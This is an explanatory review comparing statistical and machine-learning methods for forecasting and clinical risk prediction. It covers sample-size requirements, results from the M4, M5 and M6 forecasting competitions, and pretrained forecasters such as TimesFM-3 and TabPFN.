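A *learning curve* plots a model's accuracy on new data against the number of observations used to fit it. For time series, the best place to start is *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018), which used only short series. It compared eight statistical methods with ten machine learning methods, most of them neural networks, on 1,045 monthly series of roughly a hundred months each. The series came from M3, an earlier forecasting competition with mainly business and economic data. Every model was local, meaning it was fitted to a single series, and the last 18 months of each series were held out.

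They measured error with MASE and with sMAPE, which divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value and expresses the result as a percentage. These are the main figures from *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*:

| Method | sMAPE, one month ahead | sMAPE, average of 1–18 months ahead | MASE, average of 1–18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 7.12% | 11.26% | 0.92 |
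| ARIMA | 7.19% | 11.28% | 0.89 |
| Theta (simple exponential smoothing plus a drift) | 7.23% | 10.89% | 0.90 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive forecast | 8.58% | 12.77% | 1.05 |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.17% | 12.09% | 0.93 |
| Standard neural network | 8.39% | 12.29% | 0.96 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 11.67% | not tested | not tested |

A statistical method had the lowest error on both measures, sMAPE and MASE, at short, medium and long horizons. One month ahead, eight of the ten machine learning methods had a higher sMAPE than the naive forecast. But the Bayesian network had a lower MASE (0.93) than two of the weaker statistical methods, simple exponential smoothing (0.97) and Holt's method (0.94). The researchers tested only the two best machine learning methods beyond one month.

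Their main explanation was overfitting. The standard network fitted the past more closely than ARIMA did but forecast less accurately, and the three methods with the closest fit were among the worst forecasters. The software chose the ARIMA models with a score that penalizes extra parameters, but the networks had no comparable rule for when to stop training. With five inputs, the standard network had 11 hidden units and therefore 78 weights to estimate from about a hundred observations. But overfitting can't explain everything. Nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of the most similar past cases, had the loosest fit of the ten machine learning methods and still forecast almost as badly as the LSTM.

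The machine learning methods probably lost partly because none used more than the last five months as input, which left out the same month of the previous year. Removing the seasonal pattern beforehand lowered the standard network's one-month error from 9.15% to 8.16%, so a specified adjustment captured seasonality that the network could not. Makridakis and colleagues chose this kind of preparation by its score on the test months. That leakage should have helped the networks, but they still lost. The researchers conceded that much longer series might give a different result.

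### Letting the series grow

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested that possibility in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019). They collected 90 series of at least 1,000 observations from several fields and cut each to 1,000. The five statistical methods were ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, the seasonal naive forecast and TBATS, a more elaborate kind of exponential smoothing. The five machine learning methods, which all used the last ten values as inputs, were a random forest, a rule-based model, Gaussian processes, a regression that joins straight segments, and penalised linear regression.

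They fitted every method to the first 18 observations of a series, forecast the 19th, and ranked the ten methods by their error. Then they added the 19th observation, refitted the methods, forecast the 20th, and continued to the end of the series. For each sample size, they averaged the ranks over the 90 series to get one point on each learning curve. Because each point is based on only 90 forecasts, they smoothed the curves over 50 sample sizes, which also makes it harder to tell exactly where the curves cross.

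For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better on samples of up to 144 observations, the length of the longest M3 series, and the machine learning methods ranked better on large samples. Cerqueira and colleagues plotted this crossover but did not state the sample size at which it occurred. For forecasts of the next 18 values, the statistical methods again ranked better on small samples, but their lead disappeared as the samples grew. ARIMA had the best average rank overall (4.77, where 5.5 is the middle), followed by the rule-based model (4.95) and penalised linear regression (4.97). The machine learning methods used each forecast as an input to the next, so their errors could accumulate. The researchers suggest that a different multi-step forecasting method, or even more data, might have helped.

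The theory of bias and variance predicts the crossing one step ahead, but the experiment has several limitations. Ranks do not show how much more accurate one method was than another. The researchers also plotted MASE and say that it agreed with the ranks, but they report no numerical error sizes. The group averages also depend on which methods are in each group. The seasonal naive forecast did so badly that it worsened the statistical group's average, and the researchers redrew the curves without it.

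The labels matter even more in this experiment, where penalised linear regression counted as machine learning despite its specified form. The rule-based model descends from trees with a linear equation in each leaf, so of the three best machine learning or statistical methods over 18 steps, two were at least partly linear and the third was ARIMA. The experiment included no neural networks, so it does not show that the networks of 2018 would have performed better on longer series.

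Collecting 1,000 monthly observations would take 83 years. The two studies therefore agree that, for a local model of monthly sales, the specified forms forecast better. This result changes with newer methods and with pooling. The review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* describes a clear trend of improving machine learning forecasts across later competitions.

### Events per predictor

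Medical researchers usually measure the amount of data by the number of events (patients with the outcome) per candidate predictor. If 50 out of 1,000 patients die, the 50 deaths are the main limit on a model of the risk of death, because there are so few examples of what distinguishes the patients who die. With ten candidate predictors, this study has five events for each. An old rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten events per predictor.

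*Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) examined how this number differs between methods. The researchers started with three groups of patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied the patients 6 to 20 times to make large artificial groups, then fitted five methods to each group: logistic regression, a single classification tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates the two outcomes by the widest margin. Each fitted model gave every patient a probability, which the researchers used to draw new outcomes at random. Each method thus served in turn as the true model, which matters because a method tends to do best on data that it generated itself.

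The researchers fitted all five methods to samples of increasing size from one half of each group and tested them on the other half, repeating this 100 times. They called the gap between the AUC on the fitting sample and the AUC on the test half *optimism*, and considered a method to have enough data once its optimism fell below 0.01. Logistic regression typically needed 20 to 50 events per predictor, though the number ranged from 14 to 127 across the groups and true models. Forests, neural networks and support vector machines often still had optimism above 0.01 with more than 200 events per predictor. The researchers concluded that such methods may need over ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression.

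The single tree's AUC stabilised early but at a poor level, below 0.6 for minor head injury in nearly every case. A forest can have high optimism and still predict well, because it often reproduces its own sample almost perfectly. If its AUC is 1.00 on that sample and 0.80 on new patients, its optimism is 0.20, and it stays at 0.20 even if more data would no longer improve the 0.80. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found that forests and logistic regression predicted about equally well on the test halves.

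Copying the patients adds another difficulty, because with ten copies of each patient with brain injury, almost every patient appears in both halves of the data. A forest fitted to all the copies can also come close to memorising who died, which would explain why forests reached an implausible AUC of 0.988 when a forest was the true model. The researchers note that they mostly used default settings and that their data contained few strong nonlinear effects or interactions for the flexible methods to find.

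### Whether the tenfold ratio holds

Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, avoided copying records by starting with 16 datasets of 70,000 to 1,000,000 records, eight of them synthetic. They drew increasingly large samples and recorded the size at which each method came within 0.02 of its AUC on the full dataset. This target depends only on performance on held-out data, so a random forest is not penalized for fitting the sample closely.

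| Method | Median sample needed | Average events per predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 231 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | 9,960 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 342 |

The learned models needed 19 to 31 times as much data as logistic regression when measured by events per predictor, and 5 to 18 times as much when measured by median sample size. The averages are higher than the medians because a few datasets needed very large samples. A forest needed 1.2 times as many records as logistic regression on one dataset (250 against 204) and about 110 times as many on another (71,194 against 650). Forests needed far more data on the three datasets where boosted trees beat logistic regression by at least 0.05 in AUC, which is where there was most to gain from learning the form.

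Each method was also judged against its own final AUC. Logistic regression levelled off sooner than boosted trees, but at an AUC that was 0.028 lower on average. On a breast tumour dataset, logistic regression needed 558 records to come within 0.02 of its final AUC of 0.682, while boosted trees needed 19,668 to come within 0.02 of their final 0.777. Boosted trees would have overtaken logistic regression well before 19,668 records, since they only had to pass 0.682. A forecaster who chose logistic regression at 10,000 records because boosting was not yet "stable" could easily have chosen the less accurate model.

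A more direct test is how close the predicted risks come to the true ones. Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, simulated outcomes with known risks for patients from two large heart datasets. They took the sample size from an existing formula for logistic regression,

n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln p + 0.504 ln k − ln m) / 0.544]

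where p is the share of patients with the outcome, k the number of parameters, and m the acceptable average gap between predicted and true risk. For 10 parameters, a death rate of 6.3% and a gap of 2 percentage points, n is 1,182. Halving the acceptable gap raises n about 3.6 times.

On this first dataset, boosted trees needed two to three times the recommended sample even when boosting had generated the outcomes. Random forests still missed the target with more than 12 times the recommended sample, partly because they calculated risk as the share of trees voting for death, which was often zero with so few deaths. The result is therefore weaker evidence against forests that average probabilities.

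On the second dataset, of patients with heart failure, boosting met the targets of 3 and 2 points with the same sample as logistic regression, but missed the strictest target, 1.5 points, by 0.3 points. The logistic regression here used curves for nine predictors, which gave it 44 parameters. With straight lines it would have had 17, and the formula would have given about 1,210 patients instead of 2,922 for the 3-point target. How much more data a learned model seems to need than a specified one therefore depends on how flexible the forecaster has made the specified model.

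In the same experiment, the methods clearly change rank as the amount of data grows. For one set of simulations, Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues generated outcomes from a model with 320 parameters that included all interactions between pairs of predictors. None of the methods tested matched this model. The table gives the median gap between predicted and true risk, in percentage points.

| Patients | Logistic regression without interactions | Boosted trees |
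|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| 2,005 | 2.63 | 2.79 |
| 4,225 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 8,138 | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| 15,105 | 2.35 | 2.15 |

Logistic regression nearly stops improving because its remaining error is mostly bias, while boosting keeps improving. When the outcomes came from a logistic regression without interactions, the two methods' curves did not cross. In that case, the gap at 15,105 patients was 0.41 points for logistic regression and 1.76 for boosting.

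Learned models usually need more data, but no single ratio holds, and newer guidance no longer relies on one. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulating the planned study. The researcher chooses a plausible true model, a method and a target, such as a 90% chance of losing less than 0.025 of AUC, then fits thousands of models at a given sample size and counts how often they meet the target. Measuring the loss against the true model on new patients avoids the problem of optimism. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to specify the true model. If that model contains no interactions, the simulation will show only the disadvantages of a method that looks for them.

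In *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 13 large health datasets to build a calculator for forests and boosted trees. Unlike most earlier researchers, they tuned the models at every sample size. The calculator estimates the chance of reaching a given fraction of the AUC attainable with the full data, and it was more accurate than three common rules of thumb. For one type of boosting, its median error was 25% when the target was 85% of the attainable AUC with 90% certainty. That target is lenient, because if the attainable AUC is 0.80, 85% of it is 0.68, which keeps only 60% of the improvement over guessing.

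*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes a simulation of models pretrained on many other tables, with 200 to 3,000 patients and known true risks. The smallest case had about six events, or 0.75 per parameter, and the researchers included it because pretraining might help most when data are scarce. They concluded that pretraining is not a shortcut to accurate probabilities.

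### What counts as enough data

The number of patients can be a poor measure of how much data a study has. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) includes a sample size calculation for a logistic regression with 21 parameters that predicts bloodstream infections from catheters. The study needs 7,027 catheter episodes if 3.14% of them lead to an infection, and 16,621 if 1.31% do. Both samples would contain about 220 infections, or a little over ten per parameter.

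The number of events is not always the right measure of the amount of data either. In the formula that Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues used, a rarer outcome lowers the required number of patients, because an average error of 2 percentage points is easier to achieve when most risks are close to zero. The two calculations have different targets, so whether a study has enough data depends on the target.

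The number of predictors is also easy to understate. *Predicting burnout in radiology nurses* describes a boosted-tree model fitted to 219 nurses, 85 of whom had high burnout. The algorithm chose the final model's five predictors from 22 candidates. There were 17 events (cases of high burnout) per predictor in the final model, but only about four per candidate. The researchers acknowledge this and advise caution. The relevant number of predictors is 22, because searching through the candidates can itself cause overfitting.

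For a seasonal series, the number of complete cycles can matter more than the number of observations. A hundred monthly values cover about eight years, and so about eight Decembers. A thousand hourly values cover about 40 daily cycles but less than six weeks of the year, so a model fitted to them has no basis for forecasting the effect of Christmas. The learning curves of Cerqueira and colleagues measure series of different frequencies by number of observations, so the same point on that scale can represent many cycles for one series and hardly any for another.

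Pooling series gives a model more observations to learn from. The 1,045 M3 series contain more than 120,000 observations in total, so the failure in 2018 of local networks, each fitted to about a hundred observations, is weak evidence about global networks, which are fitted to many series at once. However, adding series does not always add the missing information. A hundred shops with records for the same two years provide 200 December sales figures but cover only two Decembers, and if it snowed heavily in one of those months, half of the figures reflect the snow.

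## Open forecasting competitions

In most of the experiments described so far, the same researchers chose, fitted and judged the methods, so they may have handled some methods better than others. In an open competition, many teams choose and fit the methods. The organisers publish part of the data and withhold the rest, each team forecasts the withheld part with whatever method it likes, and the organisers score every entry with the same formula. Teams cannot tune their methods on the withheld data because they have not seen it. People who know a method well also have a reason to enter it, which partly addresses Efron's warning about uneven tuning.

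Some contests ask for forecasts of events that have not happened yet. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (2025), written by the organisers of one such contest, reports that this format made accidental or deliberate leakage impossible. The format also forced teams to cope with missing data and technical failures, which academic comparisons often overlook.

The best-known contests are the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have run since 1982. Simple methods such as exponential smoothing were about as accurate as sophisticated ones, or more accurate, in the first three competitions, but the best sophisticated methods outperformed them in the fourth and fifth.

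### M4: 100,000 separate series

M4 took place in 2018. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series from six fields, at frequencies from yearly to hourly. Teams received only the values of each series, without dates or other variables such as prices.

The benchmark, Comb, was the average of three exponential smoothing forecasts: one without a trend, one with a trend and one with a trend that fades. None of the six pure machine learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality, according to University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*. This agreed with the 2018 comparison on M3 series. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Decision makers should rely hybrid forecasting models*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts,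 but the winner was a hybrid of statistical and machine learning methods and was nearly 10% more accurate than Comb.

Six entries are a small sample of what machine learning could do. Riba, Malan and Mudimu (2023), in *Machine learning methods do have a place in univariate time series forecasting*, also object that an average over 100,000 series hides the cases where such methods do well. Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of M4, so they largely decided the ranking. Hourly series made up less than 1%, but *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) found that on these, simple machine learning methods without any statistical component outperformed the statistical ones and came close to the M4 winner.

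### How Smyl joined smoothing equations to a neural network

Slawek Smyl of Uber built the winning entry. A network that learns from many series at once needs them on a common scale, and without dates it has no direct way to tell a December peak from random variation. The solution in Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, was to let specified equations handle the scale and the seasons and to leave the trend to the network. For monthly or quarterly data, the equations are

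lₜ = αyₜ/sₜ + (1 − α)lₜ₋₁

sₜ₊ₖ = βyₜ/lₜ + (1 − β)sₜ

where y is the observed value, l the level of the series, s the seasonal factor and K the number of periods in a year. A December factor of 1.3 means that December runs 30% above the level. These are the Holt–Winters equations without their trend.

The program divides the recent values of each series by its latest level and by the seasonal factors, and takes logarithms. A series in tonnes and a series in euros then both consist of numbers near zero, and one recurrent network can learn from both. The network returns a number for each future period, and the program reverses the preparation:

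forecast = exp(network output) × latest level × seasonal factor

With a level of 200 and a December factor of 1.3, an output of 0 gives a forecast of 260, the same as the smoothing equations alone would give. An output of 0.05 raises it to 273. The outputs for successive months can follow a curve, so the trend need not be a straight line.

Each training step adjusts the equations' parameters and the network's weights together to reduce the forecast error. Each monthly series has 14 parameters of its own (two smoothing weights and 12 starting seasonal factors), while a large group of series shares the network's weights. Smyl had earlier used a separate procedure to remove seasonality from the M3 series before training a network, and on monthly data that approach did worse than classical methods.

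Smyl also added a penalty for an uneven level, based on how much the level's growth rate changes from one period to the next. With a smooth level, the network mainly fitted the trend instead of leftover seasonal patterns. Smyl thinks the entry could conceivably have lost without this penalty. The program averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data in each of six to nine training runs.

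The entry therefore combined a specified form for the seasons, a learned form for the trend, pooling across series and heavy averaging, and its score does not show how much each contributed. It did less well on daily and weekly series. The second-place team used boosted trees to weight the forecasts of standard statistical methods. A plain median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as these two entries, so learning the form added little to a good combination of specified models.

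### M5: related series with prices and promotions

The fifth competition gave learned models much more data. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores over more than five years. These sales form 30,490 series, or 42,840 including totals by product, department, store and state. Teams also received prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which shoppers could spend food benefits. They had to forecast sales for the next 28 days.

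The score for each series was

√(mean squared forecast error ÷ mean squared error of a one-day naive forecast over the past data)

This measure resembles MASE but squares the errors. If a product sells on only one day in three, its median daily sales are zero, and a score based on absolute errors would reward a forecast of no sales. The organisers weighted each series by its recent revenue and gave equal weight to all 12 levels of aggregation, from total sales down to one product in one store.

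The strongest benchmark in the M5 competition automatically chose an exponential smoothing model for each of the 30,490 series and added up the forecasts, without using prices or events. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat it, but each of the top 50 did so by more than 14%. The winner, YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, had an error 22.4% lower than the benchmark's. The winners of M3 and M4 had improved on their benchmarks by less than 10%.

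| What the forecasts are for | Exponential smoothing | Im's entry | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Each store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Each department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
| Each product, all stores together | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Each product in each store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

The pattern is the same across the top 50 teams, whose gains averaged about 40% on total sales and about 3% at the product levels. Both figures describe the same forecasts, since teams submitted only product-store forecasts and the organisers added them up. The gains can differ this much because random errors largely cancel in the total, while shared errors add up. For example, 10,000 product forecasts might each have a random error of about 1 unit and also be too low by 0.1 because the method left out a holiday. Correcting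 the shared error lowers the typical error per product by only 0.5%, from 1.005 to 1. In the total, the random errors come to about 100 units and the shared errors to 1,000, so the same correction lowers the typical error by 90%. The pattern in M5 suggests that the learned models mainly captured what the products had in common, such as the weekly cycle and the effect of events.

### How the winning trees pooled the series

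Im used the boosted-tree program LightGBM and gave it past sales, prices, promotions, the calendar and labels such as the store and the product. Im trained 10 models that each covered one store, 30 that each covered one product category in one store, and 70 that each covered one department in one store. A separate model for each series would have had little data, and a single model for all the series would have mixed unlike products. For an item in the smaller of the two hobby departments, the store model was trained on 3,049 series, the category model on 565 and the department model on 149.

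Each of these 110 models came in two versions, one that used its own earlier forecasts as inputs and one that did not. In Im's tests on the last four 28-day periods of known data, the version that reused its forecasts was more accurate on average but less stable. Im kept both versions, for a total of 220 models, and forecast each series with the simple average of the six models that covered it. The loss function suited data with many zeros and a few large values.

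Other leading teams pooled differently. Matthias Anderer, who finished second, trained boosted trees for each store and then scaled their forecasts to match a neural network's forecasts of more aggregated sales. The third-place team averaged 43 recurrent networks. The team in 17th place averaged boosted trees with a pooled regression and beat the benchmark by 17.7%, so a strong entry could include a specified model.

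Makridakis and colleagues credit much of the gain to pooling, which fits the theory of global models, but pooling was not sufficient in their own benchmarks. A neural network fitted to all the series had an error of 0.961, against 0.977 for networks fitted to one series at a time. Pooling raised the error of random forests from 1.010 to 1.065. Exponential smoothing had a far lower error than any of these, at 0.671. The pooled benchmarks used only two weeks of sales and a couple of summary figures for each series, whereas Im's trees also used prices, events and labels.

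That extra information also helped specified models. When the organisers fitted exponential smoothing directly to total sales, its error was 0.470. Adding two variables, one for events and one for food-benefit days, lowered the error to 0.350, closing a little under half of the gap to Im's 0.199. The 22.4% therefore comes from comparing a learned model that had prices and events with a specified model that had neither.

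### The organisers' reading and Kolassa's

Makridakis and colleagues concluded that machine learning had become mainstream in retail forecasting. They noted that a student with little forecasting knowledge had beaten thousands of competitors, some of them very experienced, and suggested that such knowledge might become less important. They also expected the gains in accuracy to reduce retailers' inventories considerably.

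In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021), Stephan Kolassa of the software company SAP argued that these conclusions underrated the simple benchmark. He suggested taking the 7.5% as a rough prior probability that a team will beat automatic exponential smoothing. Im's forecasts had a lower squared error than the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series, and the benchmark was more accurate than all five prize-winning entries on 19.3%.

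The 7.5% is a weak basis for such a prior. Of the 5,507 teams, 2,939 made no submission after the organisers released the final month of data for fitting. If all 415 successful teams were among the remaining 2,568, about 16% of that group succeeded. More than half of all teams failed to beat a forecast that repeats the last value, which suggests that many entries were not serious attempts. A rate of 16% would still support Kolassa's advice to compare any expensive system with a simple one. The 58.5% is harder to interpret, because even the best possible forecast will often lose over a single month when daily sales are mostly random.

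Kolassa suspected that Walmart's data favoured the benchmark. Walmart keeps its prices low all year and runs few promotions, while most retailers run many. Smoothing past sales does not account for the effect of an upcoming promotion, so he expected methods that model promotions to have a clearer advantage at those other retailers.

Kolassa's doubts about cost apply even when the learned model is more accurate. If a shop has none of a product in stock and will sell 3 units, a forecast of 4 is more accurate than a forecast of 6. But if the product comes in packs of 8, the shop orders one pack either way. At one European retailer, only 168 of 929 products could be ordered singly, and the most common pack held 12. Kolassa added that the studies the organisers cited as evidence of inventory savings dealt with other settings, such as aircraft spare parts. The organisers acknowledged that they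 had no data on Walmart's costs and could not put a monetary value on the gains.

### Contests with less to learn

M6 moved to financial markets, where easily learned patterns tend to disappear as investors trade on them. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 live rounds that began in March 2022. In each round, teams gave the probability that each of 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank in the top fifth of the 100 by return over the next four weeks, in the second fifth, and so on. They also submitted an investment portfolio.

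Only 23% of teams beat the forecasting benchmark, which assigned every asset a 20% chance of landing in each fifth. The organisers found no clear connection between accurate forecasts and successful investments. On average, the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts.

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the investment results reflected skill by checking whether all 163 teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio (return divided by its variability). With so many teams and only one year of data, the standard test wrongly found differences in every simulation of equally skilled teams. A corrected version gave a p-value of 0.926, so the results were compatible with equal skill. Staněk also used the actual market returns to simulate 163 teams that chose portfolios at random. The cutoff score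 for the top 1% was about 30 in these simulations and 26 in the real contest. Luck alone could therefore have produced results as extreme as those of the leaders, although one year is too short to prove that no team had any skill.

In the VN1 contest, held in the autumn of 2024, more than 250 teams forecast 13 weeks of online sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. Its organiser, Nicolas Vandeput, reports in the forecasting journal Foresight (2025) that one team finished 12th with a naive forecast, which repeats the last week's value. It scored 50.7%, where lower is better. The winner scored 46.4% with a mixture of boosted trees, seasonal ARIMA and a seasonal index, and most of the other leading entries also used boosted trees. A 12-week moving average scored 80.5%, because it carried the Christmas peak into the new year. Vandeput thinks that a test period a few weeks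 later would probably have removed the naive forecast's advantage over the moving average.

The usual specified model in spatial prediction is kriging, which estimates the value at an unmeasured place from nearby measurements, using an equation for how their correlation falls with distance. In *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, Castruccio (2026) entered 25 methods, including boosted trees, neural networks, diffusion models and pretrained models, in five past contests, using the original data, test sets and scores. The best new entry had a lower error than the original winner on six of 29 leaderboards. The margin was larger than sampling error could explain on only one, where the best new entry was a form of kriging with a 2% lower error.

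Twenty-five of those leaderboards used simulated data, and most of the simulations followed equations close to those kriging assumes, so a learned form could improve little on it. In a pilot contest on daily rainfall in the Alps, Castruccio also released archives of past rainfall maps. With ten or more years of maps, a diffusion model predicted the distribution of rain better than kriging did. With 30 years, it also predicted the average amount better.

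Language models now rank close to professional forecasters in tournaments on one-off questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reported a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. These tournaments do not compare specified and learned model forms, because no specified model competes in them.

### What competitions cannot show

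A competition ranks whole entries, and each entry combines many choices. Im's entry differed from the benchmark in its form, inputs, pooling, loss function and use of averaging, and nobody entered the same system with one of these removed. Only 17 of the top 50 teams in M5 described their methods, so statements about what the leaders had in common rest largely on those 17.

Choosing the best of thousands of entries also rewards luck. If 5,507 equally good teams had scores that varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2%, the best would beat the average by about 7%. Luck of that size would not explain Im's 22.4% gain, especially as dozens of other teams gained more than 14%. But Im's error was only 1.5% lower than the second-placed team's, which is little evidence that Im's mixture was better. Teams also have trouble identifying their own best forecasts. In M5, 257 teams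 submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark but chose a worse one as their final entry.

Prizes for rank can encourage teams to gamble. Kolassa points out that a team gains little by finishing 20th instead of 50th, so it may prefer an erratic forecast with some chance of reaching the top ten. In simulations of M6, Staněk found that a team with no ability to predict returns could substantially improve its chance of a top rank by adjusting its portfolio to the current standings. For instance, a team that is behind gains from holding positions unlike the leader's, whatever their expected return.

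A competition's test outcomes are hidden only until the organisers publish them. After that, researchers can tune their methods on them, and a pretrained forecaster scored on M4 may have been trained on the same series.

The number of series scored can affect the results of a comparison as much as the methods do. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) includes a comparison on data from an online marketplace. When one series was scored, none of the 19 methods was significantly better than the reference and ten were significantly worse. When 1,887 series were scored, 19 of 25 methods were significantly better and four were worse.

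The winner also depends on the scoring rule. M5 weighted products by revenue, and Im's entry came first. When the organisers ranked the leading entries on every series and averaged the ranks, giving each series equal weight, Im's fell to 13th and Anderer's to 47th, while the team originally in eighth place came first. The order of the specified benchmarks also changed. An average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA had the best average rank of all 24 benchmarks, but its revenue-weighted error was 0.723, higher than the 0.671 for exponential smoothing alone. A retailer that cares about total revenue and one that wants to keep every slow-selling product in stock could reasonably choose different methods from the same results.

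## Tests of pretrained forecasters on generated and unseen series

Im had to fit 220 models to Walmart's sales before making a forecast. A pretrained forecaster does not need this step, because its developers have already trained it on a very large collection of other series, from which it learned its form. They call its use on a new series *zero-shot* forecasting. Fair tests are difficult because the collection may already contain the test series, so some of the most useful evidence comes from artificial series and from data recorded after the models were finished.

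### How TimesFM-3 works

Google Research released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. It is a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes how the model turns numbers into tokens. The model rescales each series, so that sales in the thousands and temperatures in the tens have similar values, and cuts it into patches of 32 consecutive values. Each patch becomes one token, so 96 months of data make three tokens, and 24 months make one token that is partly empty.

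Each layer of the network updates every token with a weighted mixture of other tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens' contents. The token for the latest patch can therefore draw mainly on an earlier patch with a similar shape. Some layers mix tokens within a single series, passing information only from earlier patches to later ones. Others mix tokens from different series at the same point in time, so a calendar of planned promotions can change a sales forecast. The program adds blank tokens for the future, and the network fills them all in at once. For each future period, it returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The median is the point forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% prediction interval.

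Networks commonly learn quantiles by minimising the *pinball loss*. If q is the forecast of the quantile at level τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ(y − q) when y is above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) when y is below q

For the 90th percentile, a forecast that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. The average loss is lowest when one outcome in ten exceeds the forecast.

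The developers of TimesFM-3 estimated its 330 million parameters from more than a trillion values, or about 3,000 per parameter. In *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, Sen and Zhou (2024) used 100 billion values for the first version. The parameters stay fixed when a user supplies a series, so someone with 24 months of sales has nothing to estimate and avoids the variance of fitting a flexible model to a short history.

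A pretrained forecaster such as TimesFM-3 is an extreme case of Montero-Manso and Hyndman's global model because it applies one function to any history. Their guarantee concerned the average error over series like those in the pool, and a user's series may be unlike most of the pretraining corpus. A longer history gives TimesFM-3 more input but does not change its parameters, so it may not remove a bias that refitting would remove.

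### TabPFN: pretraining on invented tables

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, applies the same idea to tables in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a borrower. It is trained on synthetic tables. For each one, a program draws a random causal structure (which columns influence which, through what equations and with how much noise), generates the table from it, and hides the outcome in some of the rows. The network receives the whole table and predicts the hidden outcomes, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

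*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the first version was trained on millions of such tables. The best strategy across all of them is to average the predictions of every structure that could have produced the visible rows, giving more weight to the more plausible structures. Training pushes the network towards this Bayesian calculation. A user then supplies complete rows together with new rows that lack outcomes, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without changing its weights. Nobody specifies an equation for the user's data, but the program that generates the training tables still contains the researchers' assumptions.

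The first version of TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns, and first place on TabArena, a set of 51 tables where the top ten methods are all pretrained models or large automated systems. Its results on BeyondArena are more relevant to forecasting, because some of the test cases there come from a later period than the training cases. On those tables, tuned neural networks fitted to the data in question still scored best. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods when Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows. These are the developer's own figures, and the simulation of patients' risks described earlier was less favourable to pretraining when the goal was accurate probabilities.

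### A test on nine known processes

Newly generated series cannot have been in a pretrained model's training data. In *Foundation or Formula?*, a study from Alexandria University, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine processes and four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values). Every method then forecast the next 12 values of each series.

| Process | Specified family that contains it |
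|---|---|
| Values that drift back to a fixed mean | ARIMA |
| The same, with an effect of the last error | ARIMA |
| Changes that depend on past changes, plus a steady drift | ARIMA |
| Yearly pattern that itself changes over time | Seasonal ARIMA |
| Level, trend and seasons that update gradually | Exponential smoothing |
| Level that jumps once, by ten times the noise | Neither |
| Logistic growth towards a ceiling | Neither |
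| Intermittent demand, with no sales in 70% of periods | Neither |
| Values that drift back to a mean, with bursts of volatility | ARIMA, for the mean only |

TimesFM-3 was tested against automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, the average of these three, and the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from a year earlier (or the last value, if the series has no seasons). These methods were given the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 was given only the numbers in the series.

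The researchers froze a protocol specifying the processes, methods, measures and five hypotheses on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before the program wrote its first forecast. The only outside proof of the date is from the following day, after the forecasts existed. But there is little sign that they adjusted the hypotheses to fit the results, since none of the five held without qualification. For example, they had expected the correctly specified families to beat TimesFM-3 by the widest margin on the shortest series, but the opposite happened.

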